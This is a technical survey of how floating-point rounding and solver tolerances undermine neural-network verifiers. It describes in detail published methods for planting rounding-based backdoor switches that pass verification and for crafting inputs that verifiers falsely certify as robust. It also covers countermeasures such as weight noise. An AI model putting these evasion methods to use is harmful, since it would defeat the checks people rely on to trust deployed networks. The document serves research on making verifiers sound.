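A bound-propagation tool could pass this test by widening its limits to allow for rounding. But it could also pass with no protection against rounding if it happens to add the two large terms in C before the bias, as the running network does, and so gets the correct upper limit of 1. Such a tool would still be vulnerable to an attack built around a different order of addition.

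The verifier α,β-CROWN passed the 2025 re-test, but a pass is limited evidence that a verifier is reliable. Murray lists α,β-CROWN among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, both in the network and in their own calculations. In 2026 Tsao and Talbot ran it on nine problems from a competition benchmark, with its built-in search for counterexamples turned off. It returned "safe" for two problems that have counterexamples when run on a CPU, and for one when run on a GPU.

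### What ordinary attack search found

Two standard attack programs did better than the verifiers on the backdoored classifier. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes the image in small steps, each chosen to increase the network's error, and keeps the result within the permitted radius. With 40 steps, it found adversarial examples for more than 30% of the images. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a misclassified point, which may be far from the original image, and moves toward the original along the boundary between classes. It succeeded on more than 90% of the images. Zombori and colleagues report success rates below 3% for both attacks on the clean network.

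Neither program was designed to find a switch. C is flat on both sides of the threshold, so its gradient cannot be used to find theedge. PGD followed the gradient of the original classifier, which for many images happened to brighten the corner pixel, and the switch came on when that pixel passed 0.05. The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from a random point. If each pixel is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, the corner pixel exceeds 0.05 in 95% of cases.

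A more specific trigger removed both advantages. Zombori and colleagues replaced the single pixel with a 3 × 3 block in the same corner and required about half of its nine pixels to be below 0.05 and the rest above it. If four must be below 0.05 and five above it, a random starting point matches the pattern about five times in a million. PGD would have to raise those five pixels and leave the other four alone, and the original classifier's gradient is very unlikely to point that way. The success rates of both attacks fell to their levels on the clean network.

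Zombori and colleagues do not report running MIPVerify on the nine-pixel version. But MIPVerify's mistake arises in C, after the network has recognised the trigger, so a more complicated trigger should not affect it. Attack search is still an easy precaution, but it gives little protection against an attacker who has tested the trigger against the same programs.

### Noise on the weights

As a defence, Zombori and colleagues propose adding a tiny random number to every weight and bias before verification. For a parameter w, the number lies between −η|w| and η|w|, and they found η = 10^−9 suitable. Trained networks generally tolerate small changes to their weights, but the switch depends on two enormous weights cancelling exactly.

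The small network shows what the noise does. For x up to 0.5, A is 0, and the input to C becomes

ω(1 + u1)(1 + u0) − ω(1 + u2)(1 + u3) + (1 + u4),

where each u is an independent random number between −η and η. The noise terms u1 and u2 belong to the two large weights, u0 to the bias of B, u3 to the bias of the constant neuron and u4 to the bias of C. Leaving out the terms that are too small to matter, this is

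1 + ω(u0 + u1 − u2 − u3).

With ω = 2^54 and η = 10^−9, the product ωη is about 18 million. The second term is therefore usually in the millions or tens of millions, and the 1 is negligible. The sum in brackets is as likely to be positive as negative, so each of the two outcomes has a probability of about one half.

If the sum is positive, such as 10^−9, the input to C is about 18 million for every x up to about 0.5, and 0 or less beyond that. The switch still works, because a C of 18 million suppresses the original scores just as a C of 1 does. But a verifier that loses the 1 still calculates about 18 million, so it finds that C can be positive, which exposes the switch.

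If the sum is negative, the input to C is at most about −18 million and falls as x rises, so C is 0 for every input. The noise has disabled the switch, and a "safe" verdict is correct for the noisy network.

Rounding could still hide a working switch if the input to C fell between 0 and 1, but for these values of ω and η the probability of that is about one in 50 million. The same argument applies to the disguised networks, whose large weights are products of many small ones. Each small weight has its own noise, so the relative noise on the product is larger by a factor of roughly the square root of the number of layers.

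The test results matched this analysis. Zombori and colleagues added noise to the small network and its disguised versions, kept the cases where the switch still worked, and verified them with MIPVerify and Gurobi. The verifier found the true behaviour every time. The results for WK17a varied more. The first three columns of figures in the table show how little the noise affects normal behaviour, and the last gives the percentage of test images for which verification detected the backdoor.

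| η | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, with backdoor (%) | Adversarial error, clean (%) | Backdoor revealed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^−3 | 98.10 | 97.25 | 4.37 | 75.85 |
| 10^−6 | 98.11 | 98.11 | 4.38 | 91.03 |
| 10^−9 | 98.11 | 98.11 | 4.38 | 98.3 |

Each figure in the last column comes from a noisy network that Zombori and colleagues selected because its switch still worked. They do not explain why less noise revealed the backdoor on more images. One possible reason is that more noise makes C larger. WK17a's switch has weights of 10^17, so at η = 10^−3, C can reach about 10^14, and 2000C about 10^17. Numbers that large can absorb the classifier's scores, which causes new rounding errors later in the network. At η = 10^−9, 2000C is nearer 10^11, and at that size binary64 can still distinguish numbers that differ by 0.00002.

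Even the lowest rate shows that something is wrong with the network, since an ordinary classifier's adversarial error would not jump from 4.38% to over 75% after a change of at most one part in a thousand. But a guarantee for a particular image requires every verdict to be right, and at η = 10^−9 MIPVerify still missed the backdoor on 1.7% of the images.

With larger noise, a drop in accuracy can give a warning without any verification. At η = 10^−2, the clean network's accuracy stays at 98.11%, while the backdoored network's drops to 37.44%. The offset of 1,000 probably causes the drop, since a 1% error in a number near 1,000 is about 10, enough to change which digit has the highest score. An attacker could probably reduce this effect by choosing a smaller offset.

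### Where the noise test stops working

A single noisy copy gives a misleading result about half the time. If the noise disables the switch, MIPVerify returns "safe" even though the original network still has a working backdoor. Zombori and colleagues suggest repeating the test with fresh noise. The noise would disable the switch in all of ten independent copies only about once in a thousand trials, although each copy needs a full verification run.

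Their alternative is to approve the noisy copy instead of the original. If the noise has disabled the switch, the approved network no longer has a backdoor, so the "safe" verdict does no harm. This seems the better choice, because a verdict on a noisy copy does not strictly apply to the original weights, however small the noise. But whoever certifies the network must then make sure the supplier deploys the noisy version.

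Zombori and colleagues assume binary64 throughout, so they do not discuss how the noise would fare in binary32, the usual format for deployed networks. Neighbouring binary32 numbers differ by at least 6 parts in 100 million, so converting the weights to binary32 would remove noise of one part in a billion. If the attacker's weights were already binary32 numbers, each would round back to its original value and the switch would work again. Noise of 10^−6 would change most of the weights even in binary32, and the table suggests that it would not harm the classifier.

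Adding noise to the weights detects a switch that needs large numbers to cancel exactly, provided that η times the large weight is far greater than 1. It does not protect against an attacker who leaves the weights alone and searches for an input on which the verifier's verdict is wrong, as Jia and Rinard did, because that attacker can repeat the search on the noisy network. The noise also does not make the solver's arithmetic more reliable, so a "safe" verdict on the noisy copy still does not prove that the copy is safe.

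Zombori and colleagues considered giving the verifier more precision than the network. They thought this might stop their attack but would allow a similar one, based on a rounding error that occurs in the running network but not in the verifier.

For these reasons they presented the noise only as a defence against their own attack, and expected other attacks to follow. They argued that exploitable differences will exist unless a verifier accounts for every detail of the implementation, including how it represents numbers and the order of its operations. Parallel hardware makes that especially hard, because the number of ways to group a sum can grow exponentially with the number of terms.

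Later work has confirmed their expectation. Szász and colleagues built backdoors that respond to the software environment or numerical precision, and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) describes others that depend on the hardware and need no trigger in the input. Murray found inputs for which rounding invalidates the guarantees of a formally verified robustness certifier.

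## False robustness claims about ordinarily trained networks

The backdoor requires an attacker who can choose the network's weights. In work presented at the Static Analysis Symposium in October 2021, Jia and Rinard considered a weaker attacker, who can choose only the input to a network that someone else has trained in the usual way. Their method produces two almost identical images, the second within the permitted radius of the first. MIPVerify declares the network robust at the first image, but the running network gives the second a different class.

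In a network without enormous cancelling weights, rounding can change the predicted class only where two scores are almost equal. The attacker therefore needs an image on which the network is only just robust, with the correct class barely ahead after the worst permitted change. Most of the work goes into finding such an image.

### Why borderline images exist

Let f(x) be the smallest margin within radius ε of an image x, which is positive if the network is robust there. Jia and Rinard prove that borderline images exist for any continuous network that is robust at some image of a class and does not put every image in that class, meaning that for every E > 0, some image has f(x) between 0 and E.

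The proof relies on f being continuous, which holds because the network's scores, and their minimum over the surrounding region, change continuously with the image. f is positive at the robust image. It is negative at any image that the network puts in another class, because the region around an image includes the image itself. On the straight line between two such images, f must therefore take every value in between, including those between 0 and E.

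The two-input network from the first section shows this on a small scale. At p = 0.5, q = 0.4 and ε = 0.02, its smallest margin is 0.1. Multiplying both inputs by a factor α changes the largest possible x in the region to 0.6 − 0.2α and the smallest margin to 0.2α − 0.1, so the margin reaches zero at α = 0.5. At α = 0.5000001 the network is still robust, but its smallest margin is only 2 × 10^−8, less than the gap between neighbouring binary32 numbers just below 0.5.

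A complete verifier has to give the right answer for such images too, and nothing in its exact encoding absorbs a rounding error.

### From a photograph to a counterexample

The attack starts from a test image at which MIPVerify calls the network robust, and it has three steps.

**Dimming the image.** Jia and Rinard multiply every pixel by α, starting with the original image (α = 1) and a black one (α = 0). They repeatedly halve the interval until they have two brightness levels less than 10^−7 apart, of which MIPVerify calls the brighter robust and the darker not. The brighter one is the borderline image. The solver often became extremely slow near the boundary. When it exceeded its time limit, they divided the remaining interval into 16 parts and tested those instead. (The proof promises a borderline image somewhere, but not necessarily on the line between a given photograph and black.)

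Jia and Rinard also use the verifier to find the worst input. They have it check whether the right class always wins by more than τ, not just whether it always wins. This only requires changing the biases of the last layer. They then look for the value of τ at which the verdict flips. Just above that value, MIPVerify returns a counterexample to the stricter property. By the verifier's calculation, this image's margin is within about 10^−7 of the smallest in the region.

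**Perturbing the worst input.** The last step uses the scores the network computes when it runs in floating point. Jia and Rinard had noticed that these scores fluctuate irregularly when a single pixel changes by less than 10^−6. Every ReLU stayed on the same side of zero during that test, so the scores would have followed a straight line in exact arithmetic, and the fluctuation came entirely from rounding error. To exploit it, they add random numbers between −2 × 10^−7 and 2 × 10^−7 to a small patch of pixels, usually 4 × 4. They move any pixel that has left the permitted region back to its edge, and keep the change if it lowers the margin computed in floating point. The program makes 1,000 passes over the image and succeeds if the margin falls below zero.

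These changes are close to the smallest that binary32 can represent. Between 0.5 and 1, neighbouring binary32 numbers are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so each change moves a bright pixel by at most about three of these steps.

Jia and Rinard also made sure that rounding could not distort the comparison of the two images. They required all pixels in both images to be between 0 and 1, and corresponding pixels to differ by at most ε, both in binary32 and after conversion to binary64, the format that Gurobi uses. The check needs only one subtraction per pixel and a maximum, so rounding errors cannot accumulate.

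### 82 successes in 320 cases

Jia and Rinard trained one network on MNIST and one on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, and two fully connected layers, with 100 and 10 neurons. They trained the networks on adversarial examples and added a penalty that discourages ReLUs from switching between active and inactive, to speed up verification. The verifier certified the MNIST network as robust on 94.63% of images at ε = 0.1 and the CIFAR10 network on 44.73% at ε = 2/255.

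The test covered only 32 images from each of the two datasets, drawn at random from the verified ones, because the verifier was too slow for a larger test. Attacking each image on five implementations of convolution available through PyTorch gave 320 cases. The attacks found a counterexample in 82 of them, and every implementation failed at least once on each dataset.

| Convolution implementation | MNIST, out of 32 | CIFAR10, out of 32 |
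|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

The Winograd algorithm reduces the number of multiplications by first combining inputs. It is faster than the other methods but has larger rounding errors. The attack succeeded in half of the Winograd cases and in about a fifth of the rest. Switching to this algorithm for speed therefore makes false verdicts more likely, even though the network file and the verifier's answer stay the same.

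Jia and Rinard do not explain why CIFAR10 was so much easier to attack than MNIST. Part of the reason is probably that CIFAR10 images have three colour channels, so each neuron in the first layer adds 48 products instead of 16, which leaves more room for rounding error.

The attack's success depended largely on how close the second step came to the boundary. It succeeded in all 35 cases where the worst input had a margin below 8.3 × 10^−7 on the running network. In 18 of these, the margin was already negative, so the third step was unnecessary. The image MIPVerify returned for the slightly stricter property was already a counterexample to the original property, which MIPVerify had reported as true.

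The other 47 successes began with larger margins, up to 3.2 × 10^−4. The random search can close margins of this size because the changes it keeps add up over 1,000 passes. The failures began with margins as high as 3.7, far too large for rounding errors to overcome. Jia and Rinard attribute the failures to solver timeouts, which left the second step unfinished, and to differences between the verifier's arithmetic and the network's. A faster solver might therefore have produced more successes.

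Jia and Rinard deliberately moved every image to the boundary, so the 26% success rate does not estimate how often MIPVerify is wrong about ordinary images. Images that close to the boundary are rare by chance. As a rough calculation, if the smallest margins of 10,000 test images were spread evenly over a range of 1, the expected number within 10^−6 of zero would be 0.01.

The images would also be hard to deliver. An ordinary image file stores 256 brightness levels, which are about 0.004 apart on the scale from 0 to 1. Saving either image in such a file would erase both the changes of 10^−7 and the fine brightness adjustment, so the attacker must be able to feed floating-point pixel values directly to the network.

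### False of the program, undecided in real arithmetic

Each of the 82 counterexamples is a failure of practical soundness that anyone with the same software and hardware can confirm by running the network once.

The experiment does not settle whether the verdicts were also false in real arithmetic. When Jia and Rinard used MIPVerify to calculate the smallest margin in a region, they allowed for a numerical error of 3 × 10^−6 in either direction. Their borderline images lie much closer to the boundary than that, since they located the change of verdict to within a brightness factor of 10^−7. The true smallest margin could therefore be slightly positive, which would make MIPVerify right about the real-number network, or slightly negative, which would make it wrong about both that network and the floating-point one.

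An exact calculation could decide some of these cases. Every binary32 weight and pixel is a fraction whose denominator is a power of two, so a program can compute the margin at a given image without rounding. A negative margin would prove the verdict false for the real-number network too. A positive margin would show that rounding in the running network changed the class at that image, although another image in the region could still be a true counterexample. Jia and Rinard do not report such a check.

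The differences between implementations show that rounding in the running network determined many of the outcomes. On the same 32 CIFAR10 photographs, the number of successes ranged from 6 to 25 depending only on the convolution routine, even though each borderline image has only one correct answer for the real-number network.

### An incomplete verifier on the same images

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation and the predecessor of α,β-CROWN. It proved the network robust at 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but at none of the 32 borderline images, all of which MIPVerify had accepted as robust. CROWN overestimates the range of possible scores, and near the boundary this range always included an apparent violation. The overestimate was much larger than the rounding errors, so it prevented false robustness claims here.

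That protection disappears if the attacker can design a network for which CROWN's bounds are almost exact. Jia and Rinard built one that takes a 13 × 13 image and passes it through a convolutional layer and two fully connected layers of 16 neurons. They drew the weights at random and set the biases so that every ReLU in these layers is active throughout the permitted region. This part of the network is therefore linear in that region, so the verifier has nothing to over-estimate.

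A single neuron, u, follows these layers. Its bias is the highest value that never lets it become active, so the largest possible input to u is 0. The network's two scores are u and the constant 10^−7. In exact arithmetic, u is always 0, so the second class always has the higher score. CROWN proved that u is never active and declared the network robust.

When the network runs, it computes its layers one at a time. CROWN, like many verifiers, merges always-active layers by multiplying their weight matrices in advance. The two procedures agree in real arithmetic but round differently. Jia and Rinard moved every pixel by ε in the direction that increases u, which brings u's input as close to 0 as the region allows. Then they ran the random search with 10,000 passes instead of 1,000. On all five implementations, rounding raised u above 10^−7 and the network predicted the first class.

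Scores of 10^−7 would look odd to anyone who inspected the network. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker can multiply both scores by 10^7 and limit the results to between −2 and 2. The second class then has an ordinary score of 1, and a rounding error of 2 × 10^−7 in u becomes a score of 2 for the first class. The attacker can also spread the factor of 10^7 over several layers, each multiplying by 10, much as Zombori and colleagues spread their large weights.

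### Unaltered images and adjusted radii

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (*Getting a-Round Guarantees*, 2022) did a second study of this kind on unaltered test images. They measured changes by Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, instead of by the largest change to any one pixel. Computing Euclidean distance takes hundreds of additions and a square root, so the distance is itself subject to rounding.

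They therefore used two definitions of success. Under the weak one, the distance computed by ordinary floating-point software has to be within the certified radius. Under the strong one, a guaranteed upper bound on the true distance has to be within that radius.

Jin and colleagues' simplest targets were linear classifiers, which classify an input x by the sign of w·x + b. The distance from x to the boundary is exactly |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, so every input closer than that gets the same classification as x. If rounding makes the computed distance too large, a thin shell of inputs lies within the computed radius but beyond the true one. To find a counterexample in this shell, they moved from x straight towards the boundary by the computed distance. They then tried thousands of nearby points, shifting each coordinate of the perturbation by up to two floating-point numbers in either direction.

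On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, the attack's success rate levelled off at about 50% under the weak definition and about 5% under the strong one. The weak rate is about 50% because the computed radius is too large about half the time, which Jin and colleagues confirmed with interval arithmetic. They then trained 45 linear classifiers on MNIST, one for each pair of digits. The attack worked on 44 of them under the weak definition, for up to 23.24% of the test images, and on 11 under the strong definition, for up to 0.16%. Most of the weak successes therefore seem to depend on errors in both the attacker's distance and the certified radius.

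For neural networks, Jin and colleagues reversed the procedure, because the verifiers only check whether a network is robust within a given radius and do not supply the radius. They altered an image in steps of length 10^−5 until the network's classification changed, measured the distance covered, and ran the verifier to check whether the network was robust within that distance. The correct result is "not robust", since the altered image is a counterexample.

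They tested β-CROWN, an extension of CROWN, and a mixed-integer encoding that runs on Gurobi. The table shows for how many images they found a counterexample, and how many of those images the verifier still accepted.

| Verifier | Network | Counterexamples found | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 1 hidden neuron, positive weights | 2,078 | 53 (2.6%) |
| Gurobi encoding | 100 hidden neurons, positive weights | 8,406 | 5,108 (60.76%) |
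| Gurobi encoding | 100 hidden neurons, unconstrained weights | 9,671 | 1,531 (15.83%) |

Only the last row describes an ordinarily trained network. For the networks in the other two rows, Jin and colleagues forced the hidden layer's weights and biases to be positive so that every ReLU stays active, which makes the direction of attack easy to calculate.

All three results use the weak definition, so some of the counterexamples may lie just outside the radius. That alone probably does not explain the high rates for Gurobi. With steps of 10^−5, the changed image will usually be a few millionths past the boundary, but rounding a distance of about 1 in binary32 shifts it by only about a ten-millionth. Rounding while the network runs and the solver's tolerance are more likely causes, but the experiment does not separate them.

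Jin and colleagues consider their attack stronger than Jia and Rinard's because it works on natural images. Jia and Rinard's counterexamples lie around a dimmed image, outside the certified region of the original photograph. The claim is convincing for linear classifiers, since the radius comes from the certificate. For neural networks, the two attacks are more similar than they appear. Jia and Rinard fix the radius and adjust the image until it is borderline, while Jin and colleagues fix the image and adjust the radius. Someone who verifies test images at a standard radius such as 0.1 would rarely encounter either situation by chance.

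Jin and colleagues also reported success rates of up to 21.11% against randomized smoothing, a method that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote. Its certificates hold with a stated probability. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, could not reproduce the result. They object that a single misclassification by majority vote may be due to chance in the sampling, and that an attack that tries many candidates will eventually find one that is misclassified by chance.

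When Jin and colleagues raised the number of noisy copies from 100 to 10,000, the highest success rate fell from 21.11% to 4.79%, which supports the objection that sampling noise caused many of the successes. Voráček and Hein constructed classifiers for which rounding makes smoothing certificates badly wrong, but for the ordinarily trained classifiers they tested, certificates that account for rounding differed little from the usual ones.

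### Tests on newer tools

Nobody appears to have repeated Jia and Rinard's search on the complete verifiers of 2025 or 2026. The closest test of current tools is the small one by Tsao and Talbot. In that test, α,β-CROWN gave false "safe" verdicts, and the GPU version of another verifier, PyRAT, gave them on two of the nine problems. But those problems come from a benchmark designed to check verifiers' correctness, and Tsao and Talbot did not search for borderline inputs.

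Murray made the closest recent search for false robustness claims, against an incomplete certifier that calculates in exact fractions. The certifier bounds how fast the margin can change as the input moves, and certifies an image if the margin is too large to disappear within the radius. Because the certifier does not round, any false certificate must come from rounding in the network's execution.

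The search starts from a test image, crosses the class boundary, and then works back along the same line to look for a point that the certifier accepts even though the running network changes its answer within the certified radius. Murray stopped after finding 30 such cases for each of three networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR10. The radii ranged from about 4 × 10^−8 to 2 × 10^−6 in binary32. They were larger in less precise 16-bit arithmetic, between 4 × 10^−4 and 9 × 10^−3, and smaller in the more precise binary64, at most 5 × 10^−15.

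Murray then searched for false certificates on the test images themselves, at the radii normally used for these networks (0.3, 0.25 and 0.141). Both images in a pair had to have ordinary 8-bit pixel values. The search was not exhaustive, and it found no false certificate on any of the three networks. Murray's analysis suggests why. A pair can refute a certificate only if the rounding errors in the two images' margins together exceed the amount by which the image passed the test plus the certifier's over-estimate of how far the margin can fall. In ordinary binary32 networks these errors are very small, and most images pass the test by a large amount.

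A complete verifier has no over-estimate, so only the first of those two amounts protects its verdicts. That should still be enough for most test images, but whether it is also depends on the weights, which the certifier does not examine for rounding. When Murray added large biases that cancel in real arithmetic, false certificates appeared for test images at the normal radii.

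## What solver tolerances let an "infeasible" verdict mean

When MIPVerify returns "safe" in its default mode, the solver has reported that the constraints describing a counterexample are infeasible. A solver that works in floating point cannot require constraints to hold exactly, because rounding would then make it reject correct solutions. It accepts small violations instead, up to limits called tolerances. Accepting these violations mostly causes false "unsafe" verdicts rather than false "safe" ones.

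### The tolerances and their defaults

The table lists the most important Gurobi settings. The values come from the *IntFeasTol*, *OptimalityTol* and *MIPGapAbs* entries in Gurobi's *Parameter Reference*, except for the relative gap, which comes from Gurobi's list of solver options.

| Setting | What the solver accepts | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility tolerance | a constraint violated by up to this amount | 10^−6 |
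| Integrality tolerance | a whole-number variable this far from a whole number | 10^−5 |
| Optimality tolerance | a solution that moving one variable would still improve, at a rate below this | 10^−6 |
| Relative gap | a best solution within this fraction of the proven limit | 10^−4 |
| Absolute gap | a best solution within this distance of the proven limit | 10^−10 |

Users can tighten the first three tolerances to 10^−9 but no further. CPLEX also has a default integrality tolerance of 10^−5, according to IBM's *integrality tolerance* documentation, but users can set it to zero.

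With a feasibility tolerance of 10^−6, the solver should always accept a solution that is feasible in exact arithmetic and always reject one that violates a constraint by more than 10^−6. If a solution violates constraints only within the tolerance, the solver may accept or reject it. Tobias Achterberg, one of Gurobi's developers, gave these rules in ChristianW (2018), *Hidden feasibilityTol during solve, more strict than default?*, to correct a forum user who had assumed that the solver adds the tolerance to the limit in every constraint.

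Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the example of a variable x that must be at most 0 and at least 10^−10. No number meets both conditions, so "infeasible" is correct. Gurobi's rules also allow "feasible", because x = 0 violates the second condition by only 10^−10, which is within the solver's tolerance.

An "infeasible" verdict is therefore supposed to mean that no exact solution exists, not that every input misses the constraints by more than 10^−6. This is what a verifier needs. But Achterberg's first rule only describes how the solver should behave, and Gurobi acknowledges that it cannot mathematically prove that the solution it returns for a mixed-integer problem is optimal.

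### A switched-off ReLU that outputs 0.1

The integrality tolerance can let a switched-off ReLU have a nonzero output. The constraint y ≤ u·a is meant to force the output y to 0 when the 0/1 variable a is 0. Suppose the bounds on the ReLU's input are loose, with l = −10^4 and u = 10^4, and the actual input is x = −5, so the correct output is 0. If the solver accepts a = 10^−5 as a whole number, the constraint becomes y ≤ 10^4 × 10^−5 = 0.1. The other upper limit, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a), allows anything up to 9,994.9, so the solver can set y to 0.1. A weight of 10 in the next layer would turn that into 1.

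Tight bounds make this leak much smaller. With u = 0.8, as in the two-input example of the first section, at most 8 × 10^−6 can pass through. Gurobi warns about the same effect in any constraint that uses a large constant to switch a quantity off. With a constant of 10^6, a variable that should be 0 can reach almost 10.

These tolerances let the solver accept behaviour that the network does not have. If the imaginary 0.1 makes a wrong class score highest, the solver reports a false counterexample. Running the network on the reported input exposes the error. Safety is then still undecided, because the solver has neither found a real counterexample nor shown that none exists.

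In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) exposed several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers. They built problems in which the network is known to be robust. For some of them, they calculated the exact radius at which robustness ends and chose a radius just below it. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025), which describes an open-source solver with an exact mode, says there is a "rather low" chance that a floating-point heuristic with tolerances finds an exactly feasible solution.

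The gap settings are mostly harmless too. They matter when MIPVerify looks for the smallest margin instead of the nearest counterexample. If the best solution found has a margin of 0.2, a relative gap of 10^−4 means the true minimum is at least 0.19998, so the gap cannot change the margin's sign. The absolute gap could change the sign only for margins below 10^−10.

### How a solver can lose a real counterexample

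A false "safe" requires the solver to exclude an input that satisfies every constraint. This can happen at several stages.

Rounded coefficients can make two compatible constraints contradict each other. In the forum thread, ChristianW had linear programs that Gurobi 8.0.1 reported as infeasible, although a colleague could solve the same models with version 6.5.2. The conflicts were in the seventh or eighth decimal place, and ChristianW suspected an unnecessary conversion of binary64 numbers to binary32. Suppose a model requires x ≤ 0.1 and x ≥ 0.1, so x = 0.1 is the only solution. If the second 0.1 is converted to binary32, it becomes about 0.1000000015, and no solution remains.

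Gurobi also treats any constraint coefficient smaller than 10^−13 as zero. This is harmless if the variable it multiplies is small, but a weight of 10^−14 applied to a value of 10^14 contributes 1 to the constraint, and Gurobi drops that contribution.

Presolve can turn such a small conflict into an "infeasible" verdict. The simplex algorithm, the standard method for linear programs, would usually accept x = 0.1 in the example above, because the violation is only 1.5 × 10^−9. But Gurobi explains that when presolve fixes a variable at one of its bounds, it in effect applies a tolerance of zero to that variable. The rest of the solver then cannot resolve the conflict by moving x slightly. When SCIP's developers built its exact mode, they switched off all the presolve reductions they considered unsafe.

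The solver's optimality tolerance can make bounds on neurons too tight. When MIPVerify computes an upper bound u, it uses the solver to maximize the input to a ReLU. The solver may stop even though changing some variable would still increase the result at a rate just below 10^−6. If that variable can change by 10^4, the reported maximum may be about 0.01 too low, which can be enough to exclude a counterexample.

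**Pruning** discards a branch of the search when the solver calculates that it contains nothing better than the best solution found so far. Suppose the smallest margin found is 2 × 10^−7, and an unexplored branch contains an input with a margin of −10^−7. If rounding error puts the branch's lower bound at 3 × 10^−7, the solver discards the branch and reports a positive minimum. In MIPVerify's default mode, this error alone cannot produce a false "safe", because the solver has nothing to compare branches with until it has found a counterexample.

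**Inexact multipliers** can make a feasible branch look infeasible. A solver shows that linear constraints conflict by multiplying each by a suitable number and adding them up to get a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. It calculates the multipliers in floating point, so the variables may not cancel completely. Suppose the sum is 10^−9·x ≥ 10^−6. If the solver treats 10^−9 as zero, it gets the contradiction 0 ≥ 10^−6. But if x can be as large as 10^4, every x from 1,000 to 10^4 satisfies the inequality. The contradiction would be genuine if x could not exceed 0.8.

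An exact solver can still use approximate multipliers. In *Certified Constraint Propagation and Dual Proof Analysis in a Numerically Exact MIP Solver* (2024), the multipliers come from an ordinary floating-point solve, and the solver makes the result valid by rounding safely when it adds the constraints.

### How often solvers make these errors

In *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming*, Hoen and Gleixner (2024) checked the search stage directly. They ran SCIP in floating point and examined every decision to abandon a branch, using exact arithmetic where faster checks were inconclusive. They tested 57 problems that SCIP solves easily and 50 chosen for their numerical difficulty, and ran each problem a second time with its variables and constraints reordered.

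In the vast majority of cases, every decision was correct. Errors on the difficult problems typically affected fewer than ten branches. That is good evidence that solvers are reliable on ordinary problems, but a single wrongly discarded branch can cause a verifier to miss a counterexample. Nobody had designed the test problems to mislead the solver. Hoen and Gleixner also used a simplified form of SCIP with only light presolving, partly in exact arithmetic, so their results do not cover errors from a full presolve.

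Solvers can fail even without large coefficients. *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (Neumaier and Shcherbina, 2004) gives an example on which many leading solvers failed, although all its coefficients and all the numbers in its solution are small integers. GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs* reproduces the problem and states that it has exactly one feasible point and that tight upper bounds on the variables usually prevent the failure. Verifying a borderline image is a similar task, because the counterexamples may occupy only a tiny part of the permitted region.

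In 2026 Tsao and Talbot compared Gurobi 12.0.3 with IBEX 2.9.1.0, a solver that computes with intervals and rounds their ends outwards. IBEX returns small boxes, each guaranteed to contain a true solution. The test problem has six unknown angles and six equations made of sines and cosines. IBEX found 16 boxes, and Tsao and Talbot compared Gurobi's solution with the closest one. Three of Gurobi's six angles were outside the box:

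| Angle | Gurobi | IBEX interval | Distance outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| t2 | 2.528671886043263 | 2.528671886043245 to …252 | 1.1 × 10^−14 |
| t3 | 2.200031289188270 | 2.200031289188303 to …314 | 3.3 × 10^−14 |
| t4 | 2.463425269084723 | 2.463425269084697 to …708 | 1.5 × 10^−14 |

Tsao and Talbot's test shows that Gurobi's solutions are not exact, but Gurobi does not guarantee exact solutions. Differences this small change the equations by less than 10^−12, a millionth of the default feasibility tolerance. Tsao and Talbot present the result as a soundness problem in a MILP solver, but the test problem is not a MILP. It contains sines and cosines, which they suggest contributed to the inaccuracy and which ReLU networks do not contain. Most importantly for verification, Gurobi found a solution, so the test is no evidence that it wrongly reports problems as infeasible.

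### Scaling the scores

Gurobi's tolerances are absolute, so a violation of 10^−6 counts the same whether the quantities in the constraint are near 1 or near 10^−8. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 10^−8 leaves their order unchanged, so every image keeps its class. But if the original scores differ by less than 100, the new ones differ by less than 10^−6, so every margin is below the feasibility tolerance.

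In the two-input network of the first section, scaling changes class A's score from 0.5 to 5 × 10^−9 and class B's from y to 10^−8·y. The effect on the verdict depends on how the verifier formulates the query.

In its default mode, MIPVerify adds the constraint that B scores at least as much as A. At the original input, y is 0.3, so the constraint is violated by 2 × 10^−9, well within the tolerance. The solver can therefore return the unchanged input as an adversarial example, an error that is easy to detect.

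When MIPVerify searches for the smallest margin, the error can go the other way. Changing either input now changes the margin at a rate of at most 3 × 10^−8, far below the optimality tolerance, so almost any solution passes as optimal. The solver could stop at p = 0.4 and q = 0.5, where y is 0 and the margin is 5 × 10^−9. MIPVerify would then report the network as robust at a radius of 0.1, although the true minimum is −3 × 10^−9. A solver may avoid this mistake by rescaling the problem internally. Neither of the original attack papers tests this case. Scores this small also violate Gurobi's advice that the smallest meaningful coefficient should be at least ten times the tolerance.

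Rescaling the scores before calling the solver could protect a verifier, but an attacker can also change the scale inside the network. Because ReLU(cx) = c·ReLU(x) for any positive number c, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's outputs unchanged. If c is a power of two, this normally introduces no rounding error either.

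Gurobi's documentation shows how similar changes can affect a solver, using a linear program with 975 constraints and 2,172 variables and a script that rescales each variable by a random factor. With factors of up to 1,000, Gurobi still finds the optimum of about −4,497.28. With factors of up to 10^7, it reports the same optimum but warns that the solution violates the original constraints by as much as 839,220. At 10^8, it stops almost at once and reports "Infeasible or unbounded model". Gurobi does not consider this a bug, because rescaling changes what a fixed tolerance means. In a robustness problem every variable is bounded, so a user could easily read that message as "infeasible", and therefore as "safe".

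### Tolerance and absorption in the published attacks

Absorption is a property of the number format, so no solver setting controls it. For example, binary64 cannot represent 2^54 + 1. A tolerance determines which constraint violations the solver ignores, and it applies even to numbers that the computer represents exactly.

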